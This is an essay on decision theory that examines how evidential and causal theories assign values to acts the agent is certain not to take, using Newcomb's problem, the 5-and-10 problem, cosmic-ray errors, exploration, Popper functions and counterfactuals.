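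In Newcomb's problem, an agent that thinks the predictor infallible gives probability zero to taking both boxes and finding the million, so that combination has no defined value for it. If the agent instead gives the combination some positive probability d, the combination is worth $1,001,000 whether d is one in ten or one in a trillion, because it pays that amount in every case where it occurs.

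Rabinowicz points out that Lewis also wanted decision theory to be usable for advising people based on their beliefs, rational or not. He argues from this that Lewis cannot dismiss agents who believe in premonitions merely because they are irrational. The same point seems to count against Lewis's assumption about certainty. Someone who is unreasonably certain of what they will do still has a choice to make, and Lewis's formula cannot be used to advise them.

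### Regularity

Lewis's premise is about certainty, but his formula requires a positive probability. In Levi's example of the endlessly tossed coin, an outcome can have probability zero without being certain not to happen. An agent could likewise refuse to be absolutely certain that it will take the $10 and still give taking the $5 a credence of zero.

The principle of regularity closes this gap. *Regularity and Hyperreal Credences* (Easwaran 2014) discusses a version on which a rational agent gives credence 0 to a proposition only if the proposition is false in every possibility the agent leaves open. Lewis and Skyrms both argued for regularity in 1980, on two grounds. First, an agent might learn any proposition it leaves open, and if it had given that proposition credence 0, conditionalising on it would leave all the agent's new credences undefined. Second, the agent would be stubborn.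 If P(A) = 0 and P(B) > 0, then P(A | B) = 0, so no evidence B of positive probability could raise the agent's credence in A above 0.

Both arguments seem stronger for acts than for points on a dial. Nobody can observe the exact point at which a spinner stops, but an agent can easily see a $5 note in its hand. If it had given zero probability to taking the $5, it could not use the ratio formula to update its beliefs.

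Easwaran replies that both arguments assume that conditional probabilities are ratios. If an agent has conditional credences that it does not derive from ratios, it can learn something to which it gave credence zero and then become confident of other such things. He also thinks the complaint about stubbornness faces a dilemma. If propositions with credence zero can be evidence, the ratio formula is wrong about what the agent should believe on learning them. If they cannot, it may not be unreasonable never to come to believe them. The arguments do establish that the agent needs some credences ready for the case in which it finds itself holding the $5. They do not show that this case must have positive probability, and they cannot defend the ratio formula against its rivals, because they assume it.

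Another argument for regularity, from the 1950s, is that an agent with zero credence in rain should be willing to accept a bet that costs it $100 if it rains and pays nothing if it stays dry, which looks foolish if rain is possible. But a bet that costs the agent $100 if it takes the $5 is harmless, because the agent can take the $10 instead.

The best-known objection to regularity is that there can be too many possibilities. At most ten mutually exclusive propositions can each have a probability of 1/10 or more, at most a hundred can each have 1/100 or more, and so on. An agent therefore cannot give a positive real probability to every exact point on a continuous dial. Hájek, in *What Conditional Probability Could Not Be*, proves more generally that every probability assignment has uncountably many "trouble spots", genuine possibilities to which it gives zero, an infinitesimal, a vague probability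 or no probability.

This objection matters little to an agent choosing between two notes, though it would matter to one deciding exactly how far to turn a volume knob. When there are only a few options, a more serious worry is what justifies giving each one a positive probability. Pruss, for instance, may have no evidence that there is any chance of his choosing the year of torture over the doughnut. Regularity also permits a credence of zero in whatever the agent has ruled out. A program that trusts its own proof that it will output "10" leaves open no possibility in which it outputs "5", and regularity does not require it to. To give "5" a positive probability, the program would need some doubt about the proof. Easwaran's framework allows such doubt, because the possibilities an agent leaves open may include some that are in fact contradictory.

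### Infinitesimal probabilities

An infinitesimal is a number greater than 0 but smaller than every positive real number. In the 1960s the mathematician Abraham Robinson showed how to add such numbers to the real numbers consistently, and Skyrms and Lewis proposed using them as credences. Pruss could then give the year of torture an infinitesimal probability ε without granting even a one-in-a-trillion chance that he will choose it. Infinitesimals obey the ordinary rules of arithmetic, so he can divide by ε.

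The difficulty is that the ratio of two infinitesimals can be anything. If taking the $5 has probability ε, and taking it and ending up $5 richer also has probability ε, the ratio is 1. If taking it and ending up $500 richer has probability ε², dividing by the probability of taking it gives ε, which is effectively zero. These are sensible conditional probabilities, but the agent needed its knowledge of banknotes to choose infinitesimals that produce them. It could have used the same knowledge to set the conditional probabilities directly.

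Easwaran's own objection is that infinitesimals make finer distinctions than credences do. Suppose one agent gives heads a probability of ½ + ε and another gives it ½ − ε, where ε is infinitesimal. If each were offered a free dollar bet on either side of the coin, the first would insist on heads and the second on tails, but it is hard to see what difference in their opinions this could reflect. Vann McGee proved that rounding infinitesimal credences to the nearest real number always yields a system of basic conditional probabilities of the kind that Karl Popper described, and that every such system can be obtained in this way, but many different infinitesimal assignments yield the same system. Easwaran concludes that infinitesimals may be a useful mathematical tool, but that we should not take every detail of them to describe something in an agent's mind.

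### Letting the probability of error shrink

One can also keep to ordinary numbers and use a limit. Suppose the agent intends to take the $10 but takes the $5 by mistake with probability e. For every e above 0,

P($5 richer | takes the $5) = e / e = 1

so taking the $5 is worth 5. The formula breaks down at e = 0, but the value approaches 5 as e approaches 0, and one can use this limit as the value for an agent that never makes mistakes. The method also helps the agent that is certain, for some bad reason, that it will take the $5. If it takes the $10 by mistake with probability e, the $10 has a value of 10, and the agent can see that it should change its mind.

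This works only if a mistake is not evidence of anything else. Soares and Fallenstein describe an agent that is almost certain to take the worse of two acts and will take the better one only if cosmic rays hit it. If the agent supposes that it takes the better act, it can infer that it has been damaged and would pay a significant sum to be reset. EDT may therefore rank the worse act higher.

To put numbers on this, suppose the agent expects to take the $5 and takes the $10 only by mistake, with probability e. A share r of these mistakes comes from a cosmic ray that does damage costing 100, and the rest are harmless slips. The probability of taking the $10 because of a ray is er, so the probability of a ray given that the agent takes the $10 is er / e = r. The value of taking the $10 is therefore

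V($10) = (1 − r) · 10 + r · (10 − 100) = 10 − 100r

| Share of mistakes caused by rays (r) | Value of taking the $10 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 10 |
| 0.01 | 9 |
| 0.05 | 5 |
| 0.10 | 0 |
| 1 | −90 |

The $10 beats the $5 only if r is below 0.05. The probability of a mistake, e, cancels out, so making mistakes rarer doesn't change this threshold. If r is 0.10 and the agent makes one mistake in a billion choices, the $10 still looks worthless. The limit as e approaches zero exists, but the agent wanted to know the value of taking the $10, and the limit gives the value of malfunctioning and taking it.

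Experience would not correct the agent either, because as long as it plans to take the $5, rays do cause a tenth of its choices of the $10. If it had planned to take the $10 from the start, and rays caused a tenth of its mistaken choices of the $5, it would have valued the $5 at 5 − 10 = −5 and the $10 at 10, so under either plan the agent prefers the act it already plans to take.

### Making the errors independent

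The obvious repair is to require that mistakes be independent of everything else that matters, which sets r to 0. Jeffrey's formula, with dependency hypotheses as its states, weights each V(A & K) by P(K | A). If the act is probabilistically independent of K, then P(K | A) = P(K), and the formula turns into Lewis's:

V(A) = Σ P(K | A) · V(A & K) = Σ P(K) · V(A & K) = U(A)

If an agent's errors are independent of the prediction, EDT agrees with CDT, which some evidential theorists will not want. Suppose an agent in Newcomb's problem plans to take only the opaque box, but with probability e its hand slips and it takes both. If the predictor can read the plan but cannot foresee the slip, the opaque box contains $1,000,000 whether or not the agent slips. Taking both boxes is then worth $1,001,000 and taking one is worth $1,000,000. If the agent plans to take both, the opaque box is empty, so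 taking both is worth $1,000 and taking one by mistake is worth nothing. Taking both is worth more whatever the agent plans. But if the predictor foresees slips as well as plans, taking both is worth $1,000 and taking one is worth $1,000,000. These figures hold for every e above 0, so EDT's recommendation depends entirely on whether the predictor can foresee slips.

Lewis does not need independent errors, because his formula weights each hypothesis by its own probability. Let q be the probability that a ray has struck, which the agent's choice does not affect. Then

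U($10) = (1 − q) · 10 + q · (−90) = 10 − 100q

U($5) = (1 − q) · 5 + q · (−95) = 5 − 100q

and the $10 is better by 5 for every q. The agent must give some credence to taking the $10 without having been hit and some to taking the $5 in spite of a hit, but it does not matter how much. Here Lewis's small denominators do what he needs them to do. The cosmic ray is a problem for small probabilities in EDT, which is where Soares and Fallenstein raise it.

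CDT can run into the same trouble, because V(A & K) still depends on what the agent believes on the supposition that it performs A. Rabinowicz discusses an agent who is certain that a process has a ½ chance of turning out well but has a hunch that it will turn out well if he starts it. Lewis's formula uses the agent's credence, which is above ½, while Sobel's version of CDT uses the chance. If the agent expects to leave the process alone and thinks he would start it only if moved by a reliable premonition of success, then supposing that he starts it includes supposing that he has the premonition, however small the probability that he starts it. Lewis thought that cases of foreknowledge like this were "much more problematic for decision theory than the Newcomb problems".

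Assuming that errors are independent also needs some justification. In a real machine, a mistake is often a symptom of overheating, failing hardware or corrupted memory, and each of these may affect the outcome. They are ignored when valuing the $10 because taking the $10 would not cause them. This is a good reason, but it is a judgement about causes that does not come from the probabilities of the agent's mistakes.

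### Exploring on purpose

An agent can also deliberately randomize its choices. Programs that learn by trial and error often choose an act at random with a small probability e, and otherwise choose the act that looks best. This gives every act a positive probability and also provides evidence about what each act does. If e is 0.01 and the random choice is equally likely to be either note, the agent takes the note that looks worse in 0.5 per cent of its choices, or about 50 times in 10,000. If that note is the $5, this costs the agent an average of 2.5 cents per choice.

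There is good reason to expect independence here, because the designer can choose a source of random numbers unrelated to rays or overheating. Exploration can also outweigh the remaining malfunctions. Suppose the agent takes the $10 through exploration with probability x and because of a ray with probability q. The share of these choices that comes from rays is q / (x + q), which is below 0.05 when x is more than 19 times q. An agent that explores this often will rank the $10 above the $5. If it gradually stops exploring while the rays continue, the share rises towards 1 and the $10 looks bad again.

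If the agent lets e shrink over time, e must not shrink too quickly. Suppose the agent explores with probability 1/t on its t-th choice. Over the first 10,000 choices, it can expect to take the less attractive of the two notes through exploration about five times, and this expected number grows without limit as it makes more choices. If it explores with probability 1/t², it can expect to do so less than once, however many choices it makes.

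Exploration is less useful for choices that the agent faces only once, and some acts, such as choosing a year of torture, are too harmful to try just to learn their consequences. Exploration also reveals what happens when the agent performs an act at random, which may differ from what happens when it performs the act on purpose. In Newcomb's problem, a predictor that cannot foresee the random numbers will leave the million in place for an agent that usually takes one box and occasionally takes both at random. This agent would learn that taking both boxes pays $1,001,000, but would get only $1,000 once it adopted that as its policy. The agent must also evaluate its acts before it sees the random number, since an agent that knows it is about to explore the $5 has probability zero of taking the $10. A program that reasons by proof can use a similar rule, which is to take any act that it can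 prove it will not take.

### Imperfect knowledge of one's own choice

Hoang (2020), in *Purely Bayesian counterfactuals versus Newcomb's paradox*, divides an agent into an epistemic system, which assigns probabilities, and a decision system, which selects the act. He requires the epistemic system to have "imperfect knowledge" of the act, meaning that it gives every possible act a probability above 0, because conditional expectations would otherwise be undefined. He argues that this requirement is realistic because the decision system may change slightly before it runs, even if the epistemic system has just inspected it and knows exactly what data the decision system will receive.

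This is a good reason to avoid certainty, but the cosmic ray problem returns. If the epistemic system would otherwise be certain that the agent will take the $5, its credence in taking the $10 comes entirely from the possibility that the decision system has changed since the inspection. It therefore values the $10 by what it expects if the decision system has changed in a way that leads to taking the $10. Whether this is a good guide to the value of taking the $10 depends on the kind of change.

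Hoang also proves that imperfect knowledge does not ensure that an agent can expect to choose well. Suppose an agent may open one of n closed boxes, and a predictor knows the probability that the epistemic system gives to the agent opening each box. These probabilities add up to 1, so at least one is no greater than 1/n. The predictor puts a reward of 1 in the first such box and leaves the others empty. The epistemic system can work out where the reward is, but it gives a probability of at most 1/n to the agent opening that box, so it must give a probability of at least 1 − 1/n to the agent opening an empty one. With a hundred boxes, this is at least 99 per cent.

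Suppose there are two boxes and the epistemic system assigns 99 per cent probability to the agent opening box 1. The reward is then in box 2, and the values of the boxes, 0 and 1, are both well defined. If the epistemic system predicted that the decision system would respond by opening box 2, the predictor would have put the reward in box 1 instead. This does not count against positive probabilities in particular, because an agent that was certain it would open box 1 could not assign box 2 a value. The problem arises because the rewards depend on the agent's credences about its own act. Hoang notes that the result does not apply to AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal learning agent, because its environment cannot respond to such credences. He considers this unrealistic for an agent that is part of the world it acts on.

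### What imperfect agents reveal about a perfect one

Using a limit to value a perfect agent's acts assumes that the agents approaching perfection resemble it in the relevant ways. Pruss's two wagers show how this assumption can fail. The first wager is worth $1.50 to an imperfect agent, however rarely it errs, but would pay a perfect agent only 50 cents on average.

Even where the payoffs do not depend on whether the agent is perfect, its probability of making a mistake may approach zero in many ways. For the agent that takes the $10 only by mistake, let s be the probability of a harmless slip and q the probability of a mistake caused by a ray, so that the probability that a given mistake was caused by a ray is r = q / (s + q). If s = e and q = e², then as e shrinks towards 0, r falls towards 0 and the value of taking the $10 approaches $10. If instead s = e² and q = e, r rises towards 1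 and the value approaches −$90. Both sequences end with the same agent, which never makes a mistake and always takes the $5, but they give different values for what that agent would get by taking the $10.

Most people would choose the sequence in which the rays disappear faster. Game theorists make a similar choice when they use Reinhard Selten's trembling-hand equilibrium, which considers small mistakes by the players and usually treats different players' mistakes as independent. The choice is easy to defend for the notes, because a $10 note is worth $10 and taking it does not attract cosmic rays. But anyone who knows this can value the $10 without considering mistakes.

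## Conditional probabilities that do not need a positive denominator

An agent that knows what banknotes are worth could have a credence of 1 that it will be $10 richer given that it takes the $10, however unlikely it is to do so. On this view, conditional probability is basic, and the ratio formula follows from it, but only when the condition has positive probability. According to Halpern's *Lexicographic probability, conditional probability, and nonstandard probability*, the idea seems to go back at least to John Maynard Keynes in 1921, and Karl Popper and Bruno de Finetti were the first to develop it formally, in the 1930s.

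### Hájek's case against the ratio formula

Textbooks usually present the ratio formula as the definition of conditional probability. Hájek objects that people had the idea of how likely one thing is given another long before they had the formula. The formula is therefore an analysis of that idea and can be wrong.

Suppose someone tosses a fair die and you learn that it landed on an odd number. Your credence that it landed on an even number is now 0. But it still seems obvious that the probability of an even number, given an even number, is 1, and that the probability of an odd number, given an even number, is 0. The probability of a six, given an even number, is plausibly still 1/3. The ratio formula leaves all three undefined. This problem can therefore arise from ordinary learning, even when there are only finitely many possible outcomes.

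Hájek finds the same problem with objective chances. On Lewis's view, if the world is deterministic, every false proposition has chance 0. So if there will be no eclipse tomorrow, the ratio formula leaves the chance of an eclipse given an eclipse undefined, though it should surely be 1. Whether the formula is a good analysis would then depend on whether determinism is true, and Hájek thinks no analysis of a concept should depend on physics.

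Hájek's example from quantum mechanics is closer to decision theory. The theory gives a chance of 1/2 that a particle will be spin-up, given that an experimenter measures its spin in a certain direction. It does not assign any chance to the experimenter's deciding to make the measurement, yet laboratory statistics confirm the conditional chance very well. Hájek also quotes Dorothy Edgington, who thinks it would be absurd if she had to work out how likely she is to do something before she could judge what it would lead to.

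Hájek keeps the ratio formula as a constraint. If P(A & B) and P(A) both have definite values and P(A) is above 0, the probability of B given A must equal their ratio. The formula doesn't constrain that conditional probability when P(A) is 0. Unconditional probabilities become a special case of conditional ones, since the probability of A is its probability given a necessary truth.

One argument for this reversal is that all probabilities depend on background information and so are conditional. Makinson (2011), in *Conditional Probability in the Light of Qualitative Belief Change*, finds this unconvincing, because what "everyone" means also depends on whom we are talking about, yet logicians do not write that into every formula. He accepts the more modest complaint that we sometimes want to condition on a consistent proposition of probability 0, which the ratio formula does not allow. He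 calls these propositions the critical zone. For an agent that is certain it will take the $10, the proposition that it takes the $5 is in this zone.

### The axioms of Rényi and Popper

The mathematician Alfréd Rényi published axioms for basic conditional probabilities in 1955. One first chooses which propositions may serve as conditions, leaving out the impossible one. In Halpern's version, the axioms then require the following for all permitted conditions:

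1. P(A | A) = 1. Every condition is certain given itself.
2. P(B or C | A) = P(B | A) + P(C | A), if B and C cannot both be true. Given any condition, the probabilities of incompatible propositions add up.
3. P(C | A) = P(C | B) × P(B | A), if C entails B and B entails A. One reaches a narrow proposition from a broad condition by multiplying through an intermediate one.

The ratio formula follows from the multiplication axiom. Let A be necessarily true, so that probabilities given A are unconditional probabilities. The axiom then becomes P(C) = P(C | B) × P(B), and if P(B) is positive, dividing by it gives the ratio formula. If P(B) is 0, then P(C) is also 0, and the axiom becomes 0 = P(C | B) × 0, which is true whatever P(C | B) is.

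Popper's axioms cover every pair of propositions, including impossible conditions. Brickhill and Horsten (2016), in *Popper Functions, Lexicographical Probability, and Non-Archimedean Probability*, use this version:

1. P(A | A) = 1.
2. Unless P(not A | A) = 1, the probabilities given A obey the ordinary rules of probability.
3. P(A & B | C) = P(A | C) × P(B | A & C).
4. If P(A | B) = 1 and P(B | A) = 1, then P(C | A) = P(C | B) for every C. Conditions that are certain given each other are interchangeable.

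The second axiom makes an exception for conditions, such as contradictions, given which every proposition has probability 1. *Popper Functions* (Koons 2017) writes out the exception by requiring that, for any condition B, either P(A | B) and P(not A | B) add up to 1 or every proposition has probability 1 given B.

Neither set of axioms guarantees that the agent can evaluate taking the $5. Rényi's allow it to leave that act off the list of permitted conditions. Popper's allow it to treat the act like a contradiction, so that ending up $5 richer and ending up $500 richer both have probability 1 given that it takes the $5. Makinson's survey of such systems includes one that Janina Hosiasson-Lindenbaum published in 1940, which avoids both problems. It requires every consistent proposition of probability 0 to have an ordinary probability function conditional on it. EDT needs at least such a function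 for each option.

### An ordered list of probability functions

A lexicographic probability system, which is an ordered list of ordinary probability functions P₀, P₁, P₂ and so on, makes these conditional probabilities easier to picture. To find the probability of B given A, one takes the first function on the list that gives A a positive probability and applies the ratio formula to it. Halpern describes the list as a series of hypotheses about how the world works. The agent relies on P₀ until it observes something to which P₀ gives probability 0, then turns to P₁.

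For the agent that is certain to take the $10, P₀ gives probability 1 to taking the $10 and ending up $10 richer. P₁ can give probability 1 to taking the $5 and ending up $5 richer. Because P₀ gives taking the $5 probability 0, the agent consults P₁, under which the probability of ending up $5 richer given that it takes the $5 is 1/1 = 1.

If there are finitely many possibilities and any of them can be a condition, such lists are equivalent to basic conditional probabilities, as long as no two functions on a list give positive probability to the same possibility. Halpern credits this result to Peter Hammond. Lists whose functions do overlap in this way can represent more. Suppose P₀ gives heads and tails probability 1/2 each, and P₁ gives heads probability 1. The agent prefers a $1 bet on heads to a $1 bet on tails, but prefers a $1.01 bet on tails to both. No set of conditional probabilities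 represents these preferences.

One can also read a two-function list as P₀ + εP₁, where ε is infinitesimal. Brickhill and Horsten prove results connecting Popper's functions, lexicographic systems and one theory of infinitesimal probabilities, including for infinite sets of possibilities. They conclude that someone who trusts any one of the three has reason to trust the others. This gives some reason to think that Popper's axioms describe a kind of probability, but it doesn't settle which function should come second on the list.

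### The repaired formula

Jeffrey's formula stays the same, but its weights, P(S | A), are now taken as basic instead of defined as ratios. In Pruss's coin case, the agent can have P(heads | loads the coin) = 1/4 and P(tails | loads the coin) = 3/4 while being certain that it will not load the coin. Loading the coin then has its $2 value again, and the agent can compare that with the $3 for leaving it fair while remaining certain of its choice. Pruss (2026) considers this solution in his post of 14 April but thinks it brings many complications. The same change repairs Skyrms's version of CDT, because the weights P(C | A & K) can also be basic.

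It also suits the agent Rabinowicz described, which has conditional credences about outcomes but none about its present acts. Let a be the probability that the agent takes the $5. The probability that it ends up $5 richer is a, and the probability that it ends up $10 richer is 1 − a. But taking the $5 is worth 5 and taking the $10 is worth 10 for any value of a, including 0 and 1, and even if the agent assigns no probability to its acts.

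Hájek has an example of an act with no probability of its own. A man tosses a coin for one day and rests for one, then tosses it for two days and rests for two, then four and four, doubling each time. The share of days on which he tosses it keeps swinging between about one half and two thirds, so there is no long-run frequency of tossing. The coin can still land heads on half the days he tosses it.

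### What could fix the values

Consider again the agent that is certain, for some bad reason, that it will take the $5. Its P₀ gives probability 1 to taking the $5 and ending up $5 richer. Here are two ways of continuing the list:

| What P₁ gives probability 1 | P(ends up $10 richer, given that it takes the $10) | Value of taking the $10 |
|---|---|---|
| Taking the $10 and ending up $10 richer | 1 | 10 |
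| Taking the $10 and ending up with nothing | 0 | 0 |

Both lists satisfy all the axioms, including Hosiasson-Lindenbaum's, and give the same unconditional credences. An agent with the upper list sees its mistake and takes the $10, while an agent with the lower list takes the $5 and never finds out that it was wrong. *edt solves 5 and 10 with conditional oracles*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, calls estimates conditional on an act of probability 0 "complete garbage".

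The axioms relate some of these values to each other. If the agent could take the $10 note with either hand, its probability of ending up $10 richer given that it takes the note must be a weighted average of the probabilities given that it takes it with the left hand and given that it takes it with the right. But the axioms allow all three probabilities to be 0.

Myrvold (2014), in *You Can't Always Get What You Want*, argues that even the standard examples of obvious values are misleading. Suppose a point is chosen at random on the Earth's surface, treated as a perfect sphere. Given that it lies on the great circle through Greenwich and the poles, how likely is it to be closer to the equator than to a pole? Half of the circle is closer to the equator, which suggests 1/2. But about 71 per cent of the Earth's surface is closer to the equator, and every point lies on some circle through the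 poles, which suggests 0.71. The circle has probability 0, so the random choice does not determine the answer, though an added requirement of symmetry could. Myrvold concludes that such probabilities are mostly "more trouble than they are worth".

He is right that unconditional probabilities do not determine these values. But the globe example specifies little besides a probability distribution, whereas the agent with the notes knows a good deal about money. If it has seen thousands of people take $10 notes and end up $10 richer, that frequency seems a good guide to what will happen if it takes one. Known chances are another guide. Lewis's Principal Principle requires a credence of x in a proposition given that its chance is x. Hájek argues that such principles are about basic conditional probabilities, since they should apply to people who have no unconditional credences about the chances.

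Causal knowledge is the most obvious guide. Someone who knows that dropped glasses break can be confident that a particular glass would break if dropped, even if nobody will ever drop it. An evidential theorist can use this knowledge too, because EDT allows causal beliefs as long as they have no special role in the formula.

*edt solves 5 and 10 with conditional oracles* uses a limit instead. Its agent consults an oracle, a hypothetical device that reports conditional probabilities and can give any answer when the condition has probability 0. The post requires the oracle to be a limit of slightly inaccurate oracles that give every possible answer with positive probability. Near the limit, the agent sometimes takes the $10 and always receives $10 when it does, so the conditional probability is correct. The post proves that, with such an oracle, the agent always takes the $10.

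In a later comment, the post's author described a case where this fails. The agent has two parts that want the same payoff. The first can end the game with a payoff of 0 or pass control to the second, which chooses between 1/2 and 1. In one equilibrium, the second part always chooses 1/2 because it thinks that if it chose 1, the first part would have chosen 0. The first part never chooses 0 in the limit, but before the limit it may choose 0 more often when the second part chooses 1. If it chooses 0 in over half of those cases, choosing 1 is worth less than 1/2. The conditional probability therefore depends on the sequence used to take the limit.

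Chances, frequencies and causal knowledge have a different weakness. They fix the value of an act only if the agent would still believe in them when supposing that it performs the act. A zero-probability act conflicts with something the agent is certain of, so the agent has to decide what to give up.

### Learning that one has done the unthinkable

Makinson compares conditional probability with a theory of belief change that he published with Carlos Alchourrón and Peter Gärdenfors in 1985. In that theory, expansion adds new information and keeps every old belief, so if the new information contradicts them, one ends up believing everything. Revision gives up enough old beliefs to accept the new information consistently. The ratio formula works like expansion, because anything with probability 1 still has probability 1 after one conditionalises on something of positive probability. Useful probabilities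 conditional on something in the critical zone have to work like revision.

Pruss's agent is certain that it always chooses the better option, that heads pays more than tails, and that loading the coin favours tails. Together these beliefs entail that it will not load the coin, so if it supposes that it does, it must give up at least one of them. The table shows the resulting value of loading the coin, assuming that if loading does not favour tails, it favours heads equally strongly, and that madness is as bad as losing $10.

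| What the agent concludes on supposing that it loads the coin | Value of loading it |
|---|---|
| It has made a harmless slip | $2 |
| It had a good reason, because loading favours heads | $4 |
| It has gone mad | −$8 |

Leaving the coin fair is worth $3. Suppose the agent thinks that if it loaded the coin, it would do so either through a harmless slip or for a good reason. Loading then looks better than leaving the coin fair once the agent gives the good reason more than half of its confidence. Madness would make an unplanned act look bad, as the cosmic rays did, whereas a hidden good reason makes it look better than it is. EDT recommends loading the coin even though the agent is certain that loading favours tails, because a perfectly rational agent would load it only if loading favoured heads.

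An observer who learned that such an agent had loaded the coin should probably draw this conclusion, and so might the agent if it found that it had already loaded it. *Conditional Probabilities*, a survey of the mathematical accounts, treats updating on evidence and evaluating acts as separate roles for conditional probability. The agent's conclusion would be reasonable as an update on surprising news, but it is a bad basis for deciding whether to load the coin, because before it acts the agent has no reason to think that loading favours heads.

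Defenders of EDT answer similar problems with the tickle defence, associated with Ellery Eells. A deliberating agent knows what it wants and believes, so its act gives it no further evidence about whatever produced those wants and beliefs. If R describes the agent's reasons, P(R) = 1, and the act A has positive probability, then P(R | A) must also be 1, as the defence requires. But if P(A) = 0, P(R | A) can take any value from 0 to 1. An agent certain that it has no hidden reason for loading the coin may therefore still infer one when it supposes that it loads the coin. To block this inference, a defender of EDT has to add a rule that R stays fixed under that supposition.

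*Egan and Agents*, a defence of EDT against a problem that the philosopher Andy Egan raised for CDT, proposes a broader rule. The rule holds fixed, as a hypothesis, a feature that is causally independent of the agent's options. If this test shows that EDT would mislead the agent, the rule replaces the conditional credences in the formula with "fictive" ones that are equal for each option. Loading the coin does not affect which side loading favours, so the agent's fictive credence that loading favours tails should be the same whether the agent supposes that it loads the coin or leaves the coin fair. The agent is certain to leave the coin fair, so this credence is 1 and loading the coin is worth $2.

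Many evidential theorists will think that this concedes too much. In Newcomb's problem, the same rule makes the million equally likely whichever option the agent supposes, so taking both boxes is worth $1,000 more. Basic conditional probabilities do not guarantee the evidential answer, taking only the opaque box, either. Suppose the agent is certain that the predictor is infallible, that the million is in the opaque box, and that the agent will take only that box. When the agent supposes that it takes both boxes, it can give up its belief about the predictor or its belief about the million. Taking both is worth $1,001,000 in the first case and $1,000 in the second. Either revision satisfies the axioms. EDT recommends taking only the opaque box if the agent trusts the predictor's record more than its belief about what is in the box.

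A defender of EDT should probably exclude inferences about the agent's own reasons and sanity but allow inferences about a predictor who has studied those reasons. This gives sensible values for the notes and the coin and keeps the evidential answer to Newcomb's problem. But V(A) was supposed to measure how much the agent would welcome the news that it is performing A, and the news that it had loaded the coin would include what that act revealed about its reasons. If those inferences are excluded, P(S | A) no longer describes what the agent would believe on learning A.

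Pruss suggests dropping the connection altogether. In what he calls primitive suppositional decision theory, the agent starts with one probability function for leaving the coin fair and another for loading it, and neither is defined by conditional or unconditional probabilities. Myrvold takes a similar view of the functions that statisticians use to give the probability of data for each value of an unknown quantity. They are useful for calculating, and nobody has to regard them as probabilities conditional on that value. A list with one probability function for each act avoids division by zero. It also closely resembles Savage's table, and whoever fills it in must already know what each act would do.

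## Counterfactuals, imaging and interventions

Someone who knows what a $10 note is worth knows what would happen if she took one, even if she is certain she won't. She knows a counterfactual, which can be true even though its "if" clause is false. Causal decision theorists use such beliefs to value acts, and their simplest formula does not include the probability of the act.

### Weighting outcomes by counterfactuals

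According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Robert Stalnaker proposed the formula in a 1972 letter to Lewis. Gibbard and Harper (1981), in *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility*, developed it. Let A □→ S stand for "if A were done, S would result". The value of an act is

U(A) = Σ P(A □→ S) · V(A & S), summed over the states S.

Jeffrey's formula has P(S | A) where this one has P(A □→ S). P(A □→ S) is the agent's credence in a single proposition, so it doesn't require dividing by P(A), as P(S | A) does. An agent that is certain that it will take the $10 can also be certain that if it took the $5, it would be $5 richer. Taking the $5 is then worth 5, however unlikely the agent is to do it.

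Division could still return through V(A & S) if that value is itself an average, as V(A & K) is in Lewis's formula. Gibbard and Harper start instead from the desirability of outcomes specific enough to settle everything the agent cares about. If the agent cares only about money, ending up $5 richer is such an outcome, and there is nothing left to average.

Stalnaker's formula also assigns a value, as Lewis's could not, to the case in which an agent who thinks the predictor infallible takes both of Newcomb's boxes and finds the million. This outcome is worth $1,001,000, and its weight is the agent's credence that the million would be there if it took both boxes. Since the choice cannot affect the prediction, this equals the agent's credence that the million is there. Taking both boxes is therefore worth $1,000 more than taking one, as causal theorists want.

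Chancy outcomes cause another problem. In *Counterfactual decision theory is causal decision theory*, J. Dmitri Gallow imagines paying $100 for a bet that returns $1 if a coin lands heads. Suppose it is neither true that the coin would land heads nor true that it would land tails. Then "if I took the bet, I would lose $99" and "if I took the bet, I would lose $100" both have probability 0, so the bet's expected value is calculated as 0 and it looks no worse than refusing. Lewis avoids this by using counterfactuals about chances. If the agent took the bet, heads would have a chance of 1/2, so the expected loss is $99.50. Joyce doubts that such a chance always exists. If you had one more child than you will ever have, he asks, what would be the chance of her becoming a dentist?

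### Similar worlds and backtracking

On Stalnaker's account, the counterfactual A □→ S is true if S is true in the possible world most similar to ours in which A is true, where a possible world is a complete way things might be. Lewis allows ties, and requires S to be true in all the most similar worlds where A is true. If a coin was never tossed, a world where it lands heads seems as close to ours as one where it lands tails, so on Lewis's account it is false that the coin would have landed heads if tossed, and also false that it would have landed tails. Both accounts need there to be a nearest world where A is true, but that world can have probability zero. Stalnaker counts A □→ S as true whenever A is impossible, which doesn't help a program that has proved it will not do A.

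The result now depends on which worlds count as similar. *Two-boxing is irrational* gives the example of someone who always insists on eight hours' sleep. He went to bed at midnight and got up at eight, and he says that if he had got up at six, he would have gone to bed at ten. This is backtracking, or reasoning from an event to different earlier causes, and it is often reasonable in ordinary conversation. Someone who took both of Newcomb's boxes and found only $1,000 might likewise say that if she had taken one box, the predictor would have foreseen it and she would be rich. She might also say that the opaque box was already empty, so she would have got nothing. Gallow thinks that many people can hear both statements as true. Causal decision theory requires the second, and *A Foundation for Causal Decision Theory* (Armendt 1986) accordingly says that the appropriate counterfactuals do not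 backtrack.

Backtracking causes particular trouble when an agent's own rationality rules out the act. If Pruss's agent backtracks, it may infer that loading the coin would have to favour heads, which is the inference that made loading look better than leaving the coin fair. If it doesn't backtrack, it supposes that loading would favour tails, as it actually does, and the value of loading is $2. Evidential theorists needed a special rule to block the inference to heads, but causal theorists don't, because they already exclude any inference that the causes of an act would have been different.

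Judged by similarity alone, the nearest world where the agent acts differently may be one where the prediction was different too. Dorst (2013), in *Counterfactuals and Causal Decision Theory*, supposes that Newcomb's predictor is right in the actual world and in all nearby ones. He finds it hard to see how an agent could trust the predictor this time while believing that it often errs in situations just like this. The nearest world where the agent takes one box is then one where the predictor foresaw this and put the million in. With utilities of 100 for the million and 10 for the thousand, Stalnaker's formula gives 100 for taking one box and 10 for taking both, so it agrees with EDT.

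Dorst also objects to treating all counterfactual dependence as causal. Suppose today is his only chance to visit the zoo. If he goes, it was true a year ago that he was one year away from a visit, and if he stays at home, it was not. So a fact about last year depends on what he does today, but nobody would say that he is causing something to have happened last year.

The usual reply is to stipulate how the counterfactuals should be read. *Two-boxing is irrational* questions whether English conditionals always work as Gibbard and Harper need, but allows that they can define their formula with a conditional that does. Gallow's causal counterfactuals hold fixed, by definition, everything except the choice and what it causally influences. Stipulating the reading protects the formula from Dorst's argument but concedes much of what he was arguing for. An agent needs causal beliefs to decide which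 similarities between worlds matter, so it cannot find out what its acts cause by asking which worlds are most similar overall.

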